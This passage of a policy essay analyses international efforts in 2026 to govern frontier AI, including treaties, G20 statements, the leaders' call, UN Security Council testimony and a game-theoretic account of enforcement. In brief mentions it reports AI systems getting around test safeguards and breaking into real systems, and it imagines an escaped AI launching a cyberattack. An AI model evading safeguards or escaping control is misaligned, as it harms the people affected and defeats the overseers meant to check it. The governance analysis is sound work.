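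The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues aims to prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, while leaving existing AI applications available. Critics can object that a halt would postpone cures and economic growth, and Bostrom's calculations of years of life show how much that could matter to people now alive. Supporters can reply that most benefits would come later instead of never, and that today's models are far from fully used.

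The incentive to cheat is a harder problem. A secret project could get further ahead the longer everyone else has stopped, so *G* grows with the length of the halt. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power it needs, which lowers *d*. A long halt would therefore need stricter inspections and harsher penalties every year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

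An agreement narrower than a halt would prohibit only specified dangers. The Red Lines campaign urges governments to agree on such prohibitions, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. No such agreement existed in early December. Prohibitions might be easier to negotiate than a halt because states give up less. But they would be harder to verify, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can prove that no model has behaved in a prohibited way.

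An agreement between the United States and China would need the consent of only two states and would cover most frontier AI companies. No outside authority would enforce it, so each side would have to deter violations by threatening to resume racing. This threat is enough when *G* is small, as in the table, but not when a secret lead could be decisive.

The two countries also start from different positions. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December. A freeze would preserve that gap, which Beijing might resent, and Washington might fear that China would use the freeze to catch up in secret. One way around this is for the United States to sell China more advanced chips in return for inspections. This would also raise *L*, since China would lose the supply if inspectors caught it cheating.

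Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centers, and that fear of this could deter both sides. The threat of sabotage would reduce the gain from racing even without a treaty. However, each government would have to judge how close the other was to dominance, and a mistake could start a war.

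### The American position and the G20

The United States held the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2026 and used it to argue against new institutions. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said before a September ministerial meeting that Washington would press members not to create AI oversight bodies. Canada had signaled that it would argue for balancing innovation and safety.

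The ministers' statement of September 2 (G20, 2026) largely reflects the American view. It calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. It also endorses the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which favor existing rules for each industry and would limit new regulation to problems those rules cannot address. The statement refers many times to "secure and trustworthy" AI but does not mention loss of human control. It does not create or forbid an oversight body.

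Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the result "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) also reports that the members overcame political differences. But they agreed on little beyond the wording. Less than three weeks later, the leaders of three G20 members, Australia, Canada and Germany, and the foreign minister of a fourth, Türkiye, signed a call for much stronger international oversight.

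### The leaders' call

The governments of Norway and Finland head the list of signatories. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and broken into real systems. The leaders make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access.
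- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, had signed the call for control of frontier AI by September 21. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them.

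The request for mandatory testing is the firmest part, though the leaders address it to companies and do not promise to pass laws. The phrase "explore creating" commits nobody to anything. The two countries that would give up the most through restraint did not sign, and most of the signatories would give up little, because few of them have a company that could train a frontier model.

### The Security Council hears the companies

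France convened a UN Security Council session on September 23, the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio spoke. According to *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, Amodei asked countries to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

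Bengio rejected the companies' claim that they cannot slow down because their rivals won't. He told the ambassadors that the race "is not a law of nature" but the product of the companies' own choices. He was denying that the companies are stuck in the bottom right-hand corner of the payoff table. He is right that each of them could stop tomorrow, but the table shows why one might not want to stop alone, and why Altman and Amodei were asking governments for rules that would bind their competitors too.

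Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. The UN Security Council heard a briefing but adopted no rules, and the American veto rules out a binding resolution on frontier AI for as long as the United States holds this position.

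Some employees of American AI companies disagree with their government. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reports that more than 1,100 employees of companies including Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which would be much harder for a government to grant.

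### China's position

On the day of the Council session, Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington for a state visit. The US and Chinese governments had been discussing a system for reporting AI incidents, which would be a modest start. A government that promises to report accidents gives up no capability and can stop reporting at any time. But a warning that a cyberattack came from an escaped AI system, not the other country's army, could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

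China says it wants international cooperation on AI, and since July 2025 it has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization. It did not sign the September call, and it objects strongly to arrangements that exclude it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, accused the United States and its partners of building "an exclusive small circle". These positions don't show whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centers, which is the most important question for a treaty. China has not had to answer it because the United States opposes new institutions.

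### The San Francisco Declaration

The agreement that angered the Chinese newspaper came out of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Reports differ on how many governments signed it in mid-November. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, gives the United States and eight partners, nine in total. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) names ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The Chinese report also gives ten, which is the better-supported figure because it comes with a list of names.

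The declaration concerns theft, unauthorized transfers and dependence on China, and does little about the safety of the models its signatories build. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

Keeping chips from China could still help or hinder a later agreement. Governments that track chips together for this purpose would learn much of what they need for an international registry. But penalties deter only if they depend on behavior. If China has already lost access to a technology, nobody can threaten to take it away for cheating, so *L* is smaller. Promising to restore access in return for inspections would make better use of the restrictions.

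### Paris and Manchester

France did not sign the September call but brought governments and companies together for its own declaration on November 9. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list does not include Google, Meta or any Chinese company. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize.

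The last promise is stronger than anything in the September call, but what it requires depends on local rules. The European Union has binding rules to comply with, while the United States has a testing framework that a company can strictly comply with even if it declines to be tested.

| First signatories | September call | Paris declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, Japan, India | No | No | Yes |
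| China | No | No | No |
| France | No | Yes | No |
| Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway, Bahrain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany, Spain, South Africa, Kenya | Yes | No | No |

Britain hopes to bring these groups together when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain's ties to the European Union, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Staying out of the September call may have helped him to present Britain as neutral between Washington and the signatories, but signing the San Francisco Declaration will not have helped him with China. Britain has also worked directly with Norway, one of the call's leading sponsors, on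 a joint statement that covers AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, 2026, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*).

Burnham presented his plan, the Manchester Compact, to a committee of senior MPs on November 30. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and for people to remain able to intervene in advanced AI. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes his warning that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months".

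*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's view that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently behave as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. A government could use this assessment to argue that even the winner of the race would be in danger. If states believed this, their prisoner's dilemma would become a problem of trust.

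Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although members of Parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight. Waiting avoids rules that might later conflict with the agreement, but it also means Britain will be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law does not require.

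The plan's prospects are doubtful. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. G20 statements also need consensus, so a text the United States will accept in 2027 may not go much further than the one from Chapel Hill. Burnham could instead gather a coalition of willing countries, which would allow stronger terms but leave out the countries whose restraint matters most. The first indication may come on December 14 and 15, when G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026).

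### Whether any of this could bind a state

None of the texts of 2026 would stop a state that expected to gain by breaking its word. They provide no inspectors, so the chance of detection, *d*, depends on what intelligence agencies and journalists happen to find out. They also provide no penalties, so the loss from being caught, *L*, is mostly embarrassment. If the gain from breaking the promise, *G*, is 8 and *L* is 0.5, a state would keep its promise only if *d* were above 94 per cent. A more basic problem is that neither the United States nor China has promised to limit frontier development.

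Declarations can still change what governments do if they lead to law. American developers, for example, have to follow the European Union's AI Act to sell their models there. Such laws give a coalition without the United States and China some power over companies, though less over governments and hardly any over models that companies use only internally.

The coalition's most powerful tool is its position in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris declaration. In theory, the Dutch government could allow ASML to sell the machines only to countries whose customers accept inspections. But the machines depend on American parts, chipmakers already own many of them, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defense.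 Threatening to restrict sales might influence a negotiation, but imposing the restriction on the United States would be extremely damaging to the Netherlands.

American pressure on the coalition would work much faster. The June order that took Fable and Mythos offline cut off allies within days. iTnews reports that European governments want to depend less on American technology but still rely on it for cloud computing, chip design and advanced AI research. A European threat to exclude American models would partly be a threat to Europe's own companies and network defenders.

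The coalition can contribute more by building institutions that the two largest powers might join later. Its members can agree on test methods, publish comparable results and try out inspections in their own data centers. One of them could also host a data center where both powers would let inspectors re-run samples of their training. Kazakhstan, which signed the September call, already hosts a nuclear fuel reserve for the IAEA.

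The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is an encouraging precedent for verifying an agreement on frontier AI, but a discouraging one for bringing such an agreement into force. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Its members still built the monitoring network, whose sensors detected North Korea's nuclear tests.
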